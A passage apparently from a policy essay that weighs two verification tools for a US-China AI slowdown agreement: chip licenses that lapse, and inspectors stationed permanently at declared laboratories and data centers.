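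Licenses that lapse look like the best of these devices. If China refused an inspection, the United States could let some Chinese chips stop working until the dispute was over, and China could do the same to American ones. That would hurt much less than a strike, and each side could reverse it. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat. They think fitting the controls to existing chips might take another one or two years. Each government would also have to give a rival some power over its economy, and trust that no hacker would find a way to use the same controls. Neither is likely to accept that early on, when the agreement would need these controls most.

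Stationing inspectors permanently at declared sites would demand less of both governments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, as they do in nuclear power plants and banks, questioning employees and examining the hardware. The United States and China would then agree on the terms of entry before anyone had been accused, when refusing would look less like admitting guilt and agreeing would look less like surrendering. But neither government could send these inspectors into an unregistered building without the other's consent.
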